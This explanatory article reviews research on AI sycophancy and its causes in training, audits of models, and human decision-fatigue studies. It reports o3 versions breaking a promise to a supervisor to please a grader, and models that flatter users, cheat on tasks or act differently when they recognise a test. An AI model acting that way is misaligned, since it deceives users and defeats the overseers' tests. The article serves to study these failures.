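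A low sycophancy score can also mean that a model is stubborn. Shapira and colleagues measured how often models changed their answers to match a suggestion, which was correct in half of the cases:

| Source of the suggestion | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| The user | 21% | 78% |
| A credible source | 27% | 98% |

Opus 5 rejected most suggestions from credible sources, including correct ones. It distinguished between these sources and the user by only 6 points, compared with 20 for Sonnet 5. Opus 5 looks much better if one tests only the user's suggestions. Neither model is an ideal judge, because one that weighed evidence well would have a low rate in the top row and a high rate in the bottom row, at least for questions it had got wrong.

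Attempts to reduce sycophancy also made the models less responsive to reliable sources. Prompts that warned the models only about deferring to the user also made them defer less to experts and textbooks, and the two reductions were closely correlated (0.87 for the four frontier models). In two small open models, Shapira and colleagues found 1,000 internal weights, out of billions, that contributed to deference and set them to zero. The models then deferred to users less and kept their general abilities, but they also accepted fewer corrections from reliable sources. When the researchers repeated the search using only examples of updating from reliable sources, about a third of the weights they found were the same.

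## What training experiments show about why models agree

A model's tendency to agree could come from the text it first learns from, the example answers developers use to turn it into an assistant, or the ratings people give its answers. The usual explanation is the ratings. Researchers have tested this explanation by examining the ratings, comparing versions of a model saved at different points in training, and running their own training experiments.

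### How ratings can reward agreement

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, has three steps. People choose the better of two answers to the same prompt. Developers train a separate program, the reward model, to predict those choices by scoring each answer. They then have the language model write many answers and adjust it to make high-scoring answers more likely.

Reward models commonly use the Bradley–Terry formula, in which r is an answer's score:

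chance that people prefer answer A to answer B = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

Suppose a user makes a false claim, and raters prefer an answer that agrees to one that corrects it 60% of the time. The agreeing answer's score is then 0.41 higher. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse an idealised version of the last step, in which

new probability of an answer = old probability × exp(β × r) ÷ a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1

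Here β is how strongly training pushes the model towards high scores. In this example, training multiplies the odds of agreeing by 1.5 to the power of β. A model that used to agree 20% of the time would agree 27% of the time if β is 1, and 65% if β is 5. A mild preference among raters can become a strong tendency in the model. If raters had preferred the correction 60% of the time, training with a β of 5 would have cut agreement to 3%.

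Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia took prompts containing a user's mistake, generated 64 answers to each that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored the answers with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. When the researchers sampled several answers and kept the highest-scoring one, larger samples led to more agreement on those prompts and less on the others. Preference training therefore seems to push models towards users' mistakes on a minority of questions and away from them on the rest. The net effect depends on the mix of questions and on how strong each push is.

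### What raters prefer

Researchers had suspected since at least 2021 that models learn to exploit raters' approval. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for evidence in 15,000 pairs of answers from data that Anthropic had used in training Claude 2. GPT-4 labelled each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or closer to the user's views, and a statistical model used the labels to predict which answer people preferred. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors. But people also tended to prefer truthful answers, and no single feature had an effect of more than about 6 percentage points on an answer's chance of being preferred.

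Sharma and colleagues then collected 266 misconceptions and compared persuasive answers that endorsed them to answers that corrected them. Claude 2's reward model scored the endorsing answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction with an explanation usually scored higher than the endorsing answer, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored lower 45% of the time. Crowd workers also chose the correction less reliably as the misconceptions got harder, probably because they could not tell that a convincing answer was wrong. The false answers did not flatter the workers, who were rating replies to somebody else.

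As Claude 2 was trained on these scores with reinforcement learning, its feedback became more biased towards what users liked, and it repeated more of their mistakes. When the researchers instead selected the highest-scoring of up to 32 answers from an earlier model, two of the three kinds of sycophancy they measured decreased.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, returned to the ratings with a stricter question. They asked whether people prefer agreement even when the user is wrong. They examined Anthropic's data, votes from Chatbot Arena, and Community Alignment, a collection of ratings from people in five countries. An AI grader, which matched the majority of three human judges on 92% of a test set, scored how far each answer agreed with the user:

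| Collection | Preferred answer agreed more | Equal | Preferred answer agreed less | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 1.5 |

Much of this preference was reasonable. For instance, when users made correct factual claims, the gap was about 14 points in the Anthropic and Chatbot Arena data. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the simple explanation that raters teach models to flatter.

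Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia conjectured that ratings favour agreement most when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, because that person shares the mistake in the prompt. Visitors to Chatbot Arena vote on answers to their own messages. When users were wrong about a moral or personal matter, the gap there was 23.4 points, compared with 3.4 in the Anthropic data and −2.3 in Community Alignment. This is consistent with the conjecture, though the collections differ in many other ways.

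Training a model on examples of justified agreement can also make it agree when it shouldn't. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* describes a 2026 experiment in which a model learned from maths problems where users offered a correct answer and the assistant confirmed it. The model then also confirmed users' wrong answers. The training examples contained no flattery, but because the users' answers were all correct, checking them and simply agreeing would have produced the same replies.

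### Agreement before preference training

If training on ratings were the only reason models defer to users, they would not defer before that training. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested this on 13 versions of small open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The versions ranged from base models, which have learned only to predict text, to the released assistants.

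They first measured the model's lead, which is how strongly it prefers its own answer to the one the user suggests:

lead = log p(own answer) − log p(suggested answer)

A model's lead is the difference between the natural logs of the probabilities it gives its own answer and the suggested one. A suggestion can change the answer only if it reduces the lead to zero or below. If a base model gives its own answer a probability of 60% and the suggested one 20%, its lead is 1.1. If the assistant built from it gives them 96% and 2%, its lead is 3.9. A suggestion that reduces both leads by 2 changes only the base model's answer, although it influenced both models equally. Comparing how often the two models change their answers would therefore make the assistant look more independent than it is.

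Every base model moved towards a claim in the prompt, and moved more when the claim came from a professor than from an unreliable source, so this kind of deference must come from the text the models were first trained on. Dropping an answer when the user objects came from further training. Base models mostly kept their answers after "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", while every version with further training dropped them more often than its base model did, even when both had favoured their first answers by similar margins.

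Some of these versions had learned only from example answers and not yet from preferences, so preference training can't be the only cause of giving way, though it may make it worse. Yao and colleagues cite one study in which most of the increase in giving way came during preference training, and another in which base models with 3 or 4 billion parameters gave way about half the time. Base models are not built for conversation, so their results may depend on how researchers present the dialogue.

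### AI judges and user profiles

Developers also use language models as judges to score answers during training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested whether a judge's scoring guide can accidentally teach agreement. From a list of 3,602 values, they picked 20 that seemed likely to make a judge favour agreement, such as supportiveness and social harmony. Claude Opus wrote two guides for each value, one emphasising it and one emphasising its opposite. The guide for social harmony favoured answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong", although nobody had asked Opus to reward flattery.

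The researchers trained Llama 3.2 3B separately with each guide. After 1,000 steps, the models agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases when the guide emphasised the value and 36.9% when it emphasised the opposite. The gap grew steadily from 0.3 points at step 10 to 3.0 at the end, so longer training might have widened it further. With a neutral judge the rate was 37.9%, so emphasising the values added only about 2 points. Twenty values picked at random had effects in both directions.

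They also tested 14 finished models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.6 Opus. To imitate assistants that remember their users, they placed a one-paragraph profile of an invented user before the user's message. With the profile, all 14 models agreed inappropriately more often, by 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of a different person made little difference.

| Source of agreement | What the researchers compared | Difference |
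|---|---|---|
| Human ratings | How often the preferred answer was the more or the less agreeable one | 1.5 to 10.6 points |
| AI judge's guide | Training with a value emphasised or its opposite | 3.0 points |
| User profile | The same message with and without a matching profile | 7.0 points |

These figures can't be added together, and they don't show that profiles matter more than ratings. The ratings figure describes data that the researchers did not use to train a model. The judge experiment used one small model and values chosen to produce an effect. The profile experiment used messages written to make the model likely to agree with the user described in the profile. Its effect also shrank when a long conversation separated the profile from the message. After 32,000 tokens of science and maths questions, agreement was only 2.4 points above the level without any added text.

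### Training models to be warmer

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, changed only the tone of five models: Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, Mistral Small, Qwen 2.5 32B and GPT-4o. They had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations to sound warmer without changing their content, then trained the five models on the rewritten replies. This method uses no raters and no reward for agreeing.

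The warm models' error rates rose on all four sets of test questions, by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common falsehoods, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The overall increase was 7.4 points, well below the range of 10 to 30 points given in the paper's abstract.

| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by the warm models (points) |
|---|---|
| Only the question | 7.4 |
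| The question and an expression of sadness | 11.9 |
| The question and a false belief about the answer | 11 |

The warm models made extra errors even when users gave no opinion to agree with. These errors account for roughly two-thirds of the 11 points, so agreement with users explains only part of the problem.

Several controls suggest that warmth was responsible. Four of the five models did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so the training had not simply damaged them. The exception, the small Llama model, lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. Warm replies were shorter, but allowing for length reduced the overall effect only from 7.4 to 7.0 points. Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on cold, matter-of-fact versions of the same replies. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the original models' to 13 points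 lower. Instructing a model to be warm, without training it, had a weaker and less consistent effect.

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that models learn the link between warmth and inaccuracy from people, who soften hard truths to protect a relationship. The rewriting may also have introduced some errors that the researchers missed, since they compared only a random sample of 50 rewritten messages with the originals. All five models are now old, and companies' own methods for making a chatbot friendly may work better.

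### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, the company could see the problem. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

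The update combined several changes, including to memory and the training data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A small change in the weights on different rewards can reverse which answer earns the higher total. Suppose the main reward scores an honest answer 1 point above a flattering one, and a reward based on users' clicks scores the flattering one 2 points higher. If the main reward has 80% of the weight and clicks have 20%, the honest answer scores 0.4 points higher overall (0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2). If the split is 60% to 40%, the flattering answer scores 0.2 points higher. OpenAI has not published the real weights.

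OpenAI's tests missed the problem. The model did well on the company's standard behaviour tests, but none of the tests used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new version. But the trial relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, the same kind of signal that the update rewarded, so it was badly suited to detecting a model that had learned to get thumbs-up clicks. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users had responded well.

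Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy, treat behaviour and personality problems as grounds for blocking a release, and give more weight to testers' impressions. In a shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

This is the best-known case of agreement increasing in a product, but it is weak evidence about the cause. OpenAI changed several things at once, called its explanation an early assessment and gave no measurements. The explanation is consistent with the experiments on ratings but does not confirm their results.

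### Pleasing the grader

During training, the person or program that scores a model's answer may not be the user. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model follows the user's wishes or the scorer's when the two conflict. They used four versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, saved at successive points in a long run of reinforcement learning that included no safety training.

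The researchers trained two copies of the earliest version and two of the latest on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In one set of documents, the automatic grader rewarded finishing tasks at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other set, the roles were reversed. The copies then did a coding task in which they had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and could finish the task by using it. These are the rates at which the earliest and latest versions broke the promise:

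| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

To check whether later versions simply responded more to any document, Højmark and colleagues also trained copies of all four versions on documents about harmless coding style choices. Some of these documents set other authorities against each other, such as users against OpenAI's leadership. The effect of those conflicts changed little during training, while the grader's influence grew. This growth was clear on average over 14 coding tests, but small or mixed on two of the four main tests. The results also do not describe the o3 that OpenAI released, which had safety training.

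None of these tasks involved a user's opinion, so the results do not show that reinforcement learning makes models flatter people. But they suggest that flattery could depend on who is grading. A model that does whatever its grader rewards would flatter users if their clicks set the reward, and correct them if the grader penalised flattery. Such a model could do well on a sycophancy test that it recognised as a test and still flatter users elsewhere.

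People also flatter for gain. For example, an employee who praises the boss's plan may get a better appraisal. But the employee usually has to keep working with the boss, and may lose the boss's trust if the plan fails. A user who gives a model's advice a thumbs-up seldom knows yet how it will turn out, and users tend to trust flattering models more. People also bias their judgements when they gain nothing themselves, as when the supervisors gave higher ratings because a worker's bonus depended on the rating. None of these training experiments gave people the same incentives as a model, so they can't show whether people or models respond more strongly to being rewarded for agreement.

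### Remedies and their costs

Few remedies that change how a model learns, or how a reward model selects its answers, have a measured effect on agreement:

| Remedy | Measured effect | Cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring guides that emphasise the opposite of values such as supportiveness (Bhattacharjee and colleagues) | Inappropriate agreement fell from 37.9% to 36.9% | One small model, and the guides discourage qualities that users often want |
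| Training on cold replies (Ibrahim and colleagues) | Errors changed by between +3 and −13 points | The model loses its warmth |
| Selecting answers with a perfect judge of truth instead of Claude 2's reward model (Sharma and colleagues) | False agreement on the hardest misconceptions was about 25% instead of 75% | Requires knowing the right answer |

The last of these shows how much a better reward could achieve, but nobody has a perfect judge of truth. Sharma and colleagues also tried a practical substitute by giving the reward model a request for truthful answers before it scored anything. This reduced sycophancy more than the ordinary reward model did, but much less than the perfect judge did.

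Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false claim. In the example with the 60% preference, a penalty of 0.41 would cancel the agreeing answer's advantage, and the model would agree 20% of the time, as it did before preference training. The penalty would stop training from adding agreement but would not remove agreement the model already showed, which matters if deference begins in the original training text. It also needs a program that reliably detects agreement with false claims, and a model could learn to exploit that program's mistakes. They derived this minimal penalty mathematically but did not train a model with it. They cite earlier work in which a cruder penalty reduced sycophancy when a reward model selected the answers.

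Warning users about a model's sycophancy instead of retraining the model does not seem to be enough. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) cites a study in which labelling a model as sycophantic changed people's opinion of it but did not reliably reduce its influence on whether they felt they were in the right.

Training that reduces false agreement can also make a model dispute correct claims. Suppose 70 of 100 users make a correct claim, and a model confirms all 70 and corrects 15 of the 30 mistaken users, so it handles 85 cases well. After further training, it corrects 24 of the mistaken users but also disputes 14 of the correct claims. False agreement falls from 15 cases to 6, but the model now handles only 80 cases well. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' main measure would show only the improvement, because it does not count objections to correct claims.

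Remedies without retraining have a similar drawback, since the prompts that Shapira and colleagues used to reduce deference to users also reduced deference to experts and textbooks. Training may already have reduced deference too much in some newer models, as Parikh's results with questions ending in "right?" suggest.

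## Audits of models as people use them

Researchers usually test a model through its application programming interface (API), which lets a program exchange text with the model. Most people use an app or website instead, where the company may add standing instructions, safety filters and a memory of earlier chats. In *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, Klem and Peters (2026) cite a review of 113 studies of sycophancy, 96% of which relied mainly on APIs. Results from those studies might not apply to the chatbots most people use.

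### The same model in an app and through an API

Klem and Peters sent the same prompts from the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole both ways to ChatGPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. They collected the web apps' answers in April and May 2026. For 1,000 posts whose writers the forum had blamed, GPT-4o checked whether each reply validated the poster's feelings or conduct, whether it softened criticism, and whether it accepted the poster's description of the situation.

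A further 1,000 disputes came in two versions, one told by each party, and the model had to say whether the narrator was at fault. Klem and Peters counted clearing both narrators as moral sycophancy. These are the percentages through the API and then in the app:

| Behaviour | ChatGPT-5.3 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3 Flash | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validates the poster | 96 → 96 | 82 → 93 | 74 → 89 | 89 → 90 |
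| Softens criticism | 75 → 92 | 33 → 64 | 39 → 61 | 40 → 46 |
| Accepts the poster's description | 63 → 93 | 45 → 60 | 63 → 59 | 62 → 63 |
| Clears both narrators | 20 → 45 | 22 → 38 | 11 → 21 | 82 → 43 |

On average across the four behaviours, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini were 10 to 18 points more sycophantic in the app, and DeepSeek was 8 points less so. Run-to-run noise doesn't explain the differences. Klem and Peters ran every prompt three times in the apps, and all three runs led to the same conclusion in 15 of the 16 comparisons.

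The bottom row is the most reliable because it doesn't depend on an LLM judge. It also covers both sides of each quarrel, whereas the 11-model comparison with people covered only one. Still, a model that is lenient to everyone would also clear both sides.

The other rows depend on GPT-4o, which found more sycophancy than people did. Two annotators read 100 of the replies. Among those on which they agreed, they thought 30% accepted the poster's description too readily, while GPT-4o put the figure at 52% (kappa 0.29). If GPT-4o makes the same kinds of mistake on both sets of replies, then

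measured gap = (share of sycophantic replies it flags − share of other replies it flags) × true gap

The first factor is below 1 for any imperfect judge, so these mistakes would make the gap look smaller than it is. But if the style of the apps' replies, such as a warmer tone, affects GPT-4o's judgements, its mistakes could make a gap appear where none exists.

DeepSeek's 39-point drop in the bottom row is the largest difference in the study. Klem and Peters suggest that it may partly reflect the value placed on social harmony in China, where DeepSeek is based. Culture alone can't explain the drop, since the same company provides both the app and the API. Through the API, DeepSeek cleared both narrators in 82% of disputes, and this may matter more. It means DeepSeek answered "not at fault" to at least 82% of the API prompts, which looks more like a default answer than sympathy with particular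 narrators.

The study doesn't show which feature of the apps causes the differences, and the apps keep changing. On 5 May, partway through data collection, OpenAI replaced GPT-5.3 with GPT-5.5 as ChatGPT's default model, so Klem and Peters had to select GPT-5.3 to finish their experiment.

Apps don't always make a model more flattering. Klem and Peters describe an earlier audit by Kirgis and colleagues, who used a language model to play users in 20-turn conversations with OpenAI's models. Another model rated the intensity of overt praise or sycophancy in each reply, up to a maximum of 3. GPT-4o averaged 1.98 through the API and 1.66 in ChatGPT, while GPT-5 averaged 0.77 and 0.78. Kirgis and colleagues did not test whether the difference for GPT-4o was statistically significant. The two audits don't contradict each other, because Kirgis and colleagues used longer conversations and measured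 praise rather than moral verdicts. But no single correction would turn an API result into an app result.

### Three generations of Gemini

Sycophancy can rise suddenly from one version of a model to the next, as it did in the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025. *The Granularity Gap* (Keough, 2026) looked for a longer trend in eight models from three generations of Google's Gemini, using 350 prompts designed to tempt a model into agreeing, such as demands for praise of the user's intellect or false statements backed by a claim of expertise. The models answered with no added instructions, with a short instruction to correct false premises, or with a longer procedure for checking the user's claims. Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview scored the answers from 1 (neutral) to 5 (enthusiastic validation).

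Without special instructions, the average sycophancy score rose from 1.90 for Gemini 2.0 to 2.64 for Gemini 2.5. The average for all eight models was 2.21, which implies that the score fell back to about 2.0 for Gemini 3.0. The bigger model in a generation was not always less sycophantic. Across all three kinds of instruction, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.94 and the smaller 2.5 Flash scored 1.71, but in the next generation Pro scored 1.46 and Flash scored 1.53.

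The judge was also one of the eight models tested, and it received the lowest score. Keough found no sign that it favoured its own generation, and a DeepSeek model that rescored some of the answers was more lenient than the Gemini judge. The human check was weak because the five raters included Keough and members of his family. Despite these problems, the rise in Gemini 2.5 is large enough to be credible, but the difference between Gemini 2.0 and 3.0 is too small. The study ended in January 2026, before Gemini 4.

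The short instruction worked better than the long procedure in seven of the eight models. It cut the average score on demands for praise from 3.27 to 1.28. But every prompt encouraged the models to agree, so the test couldn't show whether the instruction also made them dispute users who were right.

Keough also found that whether a model refused a request explained only 29% of the variance in its sycophancy scores. A user who asks for praise of a bad poem isn't asking for anything harmful, so the model has no reason to refuse. Many safety tests measure refusals. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model rarely refused harmless requests and handled single harmful requests slightly less well than Opus 5 did, but these results don't measure how often it flatters people.

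### Developers' own scores

A system card is a developer's report on the tests it ran on a model, usually published at release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two levels of safeguards, describes a large automated audit that measures sycophancy directly. In about 4,100 sessions, an investigator model set up a scenario, played the user and often supplied the results when the tested model tried to use tools. Claude Mythos 5 then read each transcript and scored it out of 10 on several dozen qualities, including sycophancy, defined as "unprompted excessive praise, agreement, or contrition".

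Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 was less sycophantic than its earlier models. It was also less warm than Mythos 5 and more often discouraging or moralising. Anthropic similarly reported that Claude Sonnet 5's sycophancy was "markedly improved" over Sonnet 4.6, while discouraging and moralising replies became slightly more common. This fits the training experiments in which warmer models agreed with more false beliefs, though the audit doesn't show that one change caused the other.

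A model with a lower sycophancy score can still give in to other kinds of pressure. Mythos 5.1 was somewhat more willing than Opus 5 to accept claims of authority that it couldn't verify. It also followed a company's standing instructions to assert something false but fairly harmless more often than other recent Claude models did.

The scores are hard to interpret on their own. The judge rates nearly every transcript on every quality, so a session about deleting files can count towards the sycophancy average. Suppose a model flatters users in half of the sessions where they show it their work, and in no others. Its overall rate of flattery is 10% if those sessions make up a fifth of the audit, and 20% if they make up two-fifths. Anthropic therefore recommends using the scores mainly to compare models that have been through the same audit. The audit does not compare models with people.

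For the same reason, scores from different developers can't be compared. A result from OpenAI or Google would depend on that company's scenarios, definition and judge. Even model rankings can change with the test, as Klem and Peters illustrate with two academic benchmarks. Among the models tested on both, Gemini ranked as the most sycophantic on SycEval, which mostly measures agreement with users' factual claims, and the least sycophantic on ELEPHANT, which measures social sycophancy.

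Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that when the company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model scored better on "a set of evals someone built".

### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to detect that it is being tested. If a model behaves differently when it detects a test, even a well-designed audit may not show how the model treats ordinary users.

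Anthropic examined whether Claude Mythos 5.2 acts differently when it thinks it is being tested. Mythos 5.2 is the same model as Claude Fable 5.2 with fewer safeguards (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). cheema (2026) explains the method in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states examined transcripts from the behavioural audit. A judge model then scored each transcript from 1 to 10 on whether the model treated the situation as a test and "lets that awareness shape a substantive choice". A score of 6 or more meant that the internal evidence was connected to a specific choice or action. For Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

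The 43% covers all the audit's scenarios, not only those about flattery, and it doesn't show whether the model behaved better or worse as a result. cheema mainly criticises Anthropic for giving almost no estimate of the effect's direction or size.

Both matter when comparing versions of a model. Suppose a model flatters users in 20% of ordinary conversations but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 35% of an audit's scenarios as tests, the audit will measure a flattery rate of 13%. If a later version recognises 43%, the measured rate will fall to 11.4%, although users will get just as much flattery as before.

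Some evidence suggests that models behave better when they detect a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Fable 5.2 a task that it could cheat on, with or without a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The line reduced the cheating rate from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%. This was a quick test of a single task, and peralice calls the results tentative. Anthropic reported modest increases in some kinds of misbehaviour, including cooperation with misuse, when it suppressed the internal signals of test awareness in the older Claude Opus 4.6 (quoted by thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*).

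Hsu and Arnesen (2026), researchers at OpenAI, found a gap in the opposite direction. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* compares how six models handled warnings and restrictions during long tasks in tests and in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it what the test measured improved its results substantially, and telling it the wrong objective made them substantially worse.

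None of these experiments measured sycophancy, but Hsu and Arnesen's result suggests how test awareness could affect it. A model that takes a quarrel between flatmates for a test of honesty might criticise the user more than usual, and one that takes it for a test of empathy might criticise less. The test could therefore understate or overstate the model's usual sycophancy, and a developer can't correct for the error without knowing what the model took the test to measure.

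Studies of people may have the same weakness. The federal judges, for example, knew that nobody would appeal their rulings. But there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

### One question or a whole conversation

Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, tested people and a model as advisers in the same kind of live conversation. They recruited 600 people online. Those who made the decisions were entered in a lottery for £97 and chose how much of the prize they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. Some decided alone, and others first discussed the choice by text with another participant or with ChatGPT-5.5. The researchers carried out the winner's decision with real money.

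This comparison gives a better human baseline for agreement than Reddit comments, because the model and the human advisers had the same task and similar instructions. ChatGPT-5.5 affirmed what the user planned to do in 87% of conversations, and the human advisers did so in 47%. Open disagreement was rare in both groups, at 0% for the model and 3% for people. Length may explain part of the 40-point gap, because the model wrote 525 words per conversation and people wrote 65, so the model had many more opportunities to say something approving.

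Participants rated the model as more trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but it did not clearly change how much they gave. They gave an average of £25.80 after talking to the model, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 without advice. The difference between the model's group and the group without advice has a margin of error of about £6, so the model might have had no effect or reduced donations by several pounds.

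Maier and colleagues also asked the model directly how it would divide the money. It gave the full £97 to charity in 20 of 20 runs, whether the prompt made it the participant or the adviser. When it suggested a donation in conversation, the average was £36.70, compared with £35.90 for the human advisers, a difference well within the margin of error.

They explain that the human advisers resembled the people they advised because both came from the same pool of participants, whereas the model adapted to the user's view. The averages alone don't prove this. A direct check would test whether the model suggested larger amounts to users who already wanted to give more. But the model's advice was about £60 below the answer it gave when asked directly, so a test using only the direct question would have predicted the advice very badly.

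The same test would also have made the model look perfectly consistent, since its answer never varied. In conversation, its suggestions had a standard deviation of £18.40, slightly more than the £16.30 for the human advisers. Everyone was deciding about the same prize and charity, so a noise audit would count this variation as noise. Some of it may be reasonable, because a user who is short of money has a good reason to keep more of the prize.

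Repeating a single question measures how consistently a model answers that question, but the result may not apply to the advice it gives users. To test the advice, researchers would need to keep the decision the same, vary what users want and say, and measure how much the recommendations change.

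## Long sequences of decisions and the question of fatigue

Legal writers often argue for AI in the courts by pointing out that people who judge cases all day get tired and hungry, while computer programs do not. Many cite the same study of Israeli parole hearings. Chatziathanasiou (2022), in *Beware the Lure of Narratives*, found the argument in scholarly papers, policy reports and opinion pieces, and considers the study too doubtful to support it. The evidence that people's judgements change as they tire is mixed. Models don't tire from one conversation to the next, but their verdicts can change when they judge many cases in one conversation.

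### Parole decisions between meals

*Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) covers 1,112 rulings that eight judges made over 50 days. The judges heard 14 to 35 cases a day, spent about six minutes on each, and stopped twice to eat. They approved about 65% of requests at the start of a session, almost none by the end, and about 65% again after the break. The pattern remained after the researchers allowed for the crime, time served, previous prison terms and plans for rehabilitation.

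Their explanation is that repeated decisions tire judges, who then choose the easier option of leaving the prisoner where they are. Approvals did seem to take more work. Hearings that ended in approval lasted 7.4 minutes on average, compared with 5.2 for refusals, and their written verdicts were almost twice as long.

This explanation assumes that prisoners who came late in a session had cases as good as those who came early. Danziger and colleagues argued that the order depended on when each prisoner's lawyer arrived, and that judges knew nothing about the next case when they decided to take a break. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard interviewed people involved in the hearings and concluded that the order was not random. They reported that prisoners without a lawyer, who were less likely to get parole, usually came last. Danziger and colleagues replied that approvals still fell after they accounted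 for whether prisoners had a lawyer. But Glöckner (2016) notes in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited* that they did not report whether the fall was still as large.

Glöckner also used simulations to show that a judge who never tires could produce a similar pattern. If approvals take seven minutes and refusals take five, a judge with six minutes left before lunch has time only for a refusal. A judge who can guess a case's length, perhaps from the thickness of the file, will put off the longer cases, so the first ruling after lunch may be a postponed approval. In the simulations, approvals fell steeply during each session although the judge decided every case on its merits. Danziger and colleagues had left out the last 5% of rulings in each session, and doing the same in the simulations made the fall steeper.

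Two of the original authors later studied new data from the same setting. In *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism*, Meier, Levav and colleagues (2025) analysed 804 rulings and kept the cases at the end of each session. Approvals fell from 60% to around 30%, about half the original drop. The fall did not depend on whether a lawyer was present, and the researchers found little support for several predictions of Glöckner's theory.

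The pattern therefore seems to be real but smaller than first reported, and its cause is still uncertain. The two papers disagree about how the order of cases was set. According to the later one, officials said the prison service set it at random, though vans or lawyers arriving late could change it. Only about 40% of the prisoners in the new data had a lawyer, so lawyers' arrival times can't have determined the order of most of those cases.

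### Nurses at the start and end of a shift

*No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare* (Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues, 2025) is a registered report on 174 nurses at a Swedish medical helpline. This means that a journal accepted the study's plan before the researchers saw the data. They collected 231,076 call records, but the main tests used only the small parts of the data that allowed a fair comparison.

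In the early afternoon, nurses near the end of a morning shift worked alongside nurses who had just started, and calls reached them in essentially random order. On average, the morning nurses had worked for 6.5 hours and taken about 26 calls, compared with 0.6 hours and about four calls for the afternoon nurses. A separate test compared calls taken just before and just after a break during busy periods.

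Andersson and colleagues expected tired nurses to make cautious decisions, giving higher ratings on a scale of urgency from 0 to 4. They also expected them to rely on habit and choose their own most common rating for that type of complaint. These are the differences between tired and rested nurses, with 95% intervals:

| Comparison | Urgency rating | Odds of choosing the usual rating |
|---|---|---|
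| End of shift and start of shift | +0.07 points (0.00 to +0.15) | ×1.07 (0.94 to 1.20) |
| Before and after a break | −0.06 points (−0.15 to +0.03) | ×0.91 (0.77 to 1.06) |

None of the four differences is clearly in the expected direction. Andersson and colleagues report Bayes factors, which measure how much more likely the data are under one hypothesis than under another. In every test, the data were more than 22 times as likely under the hypothesis of no effect as under the hypothesis of fatigue.

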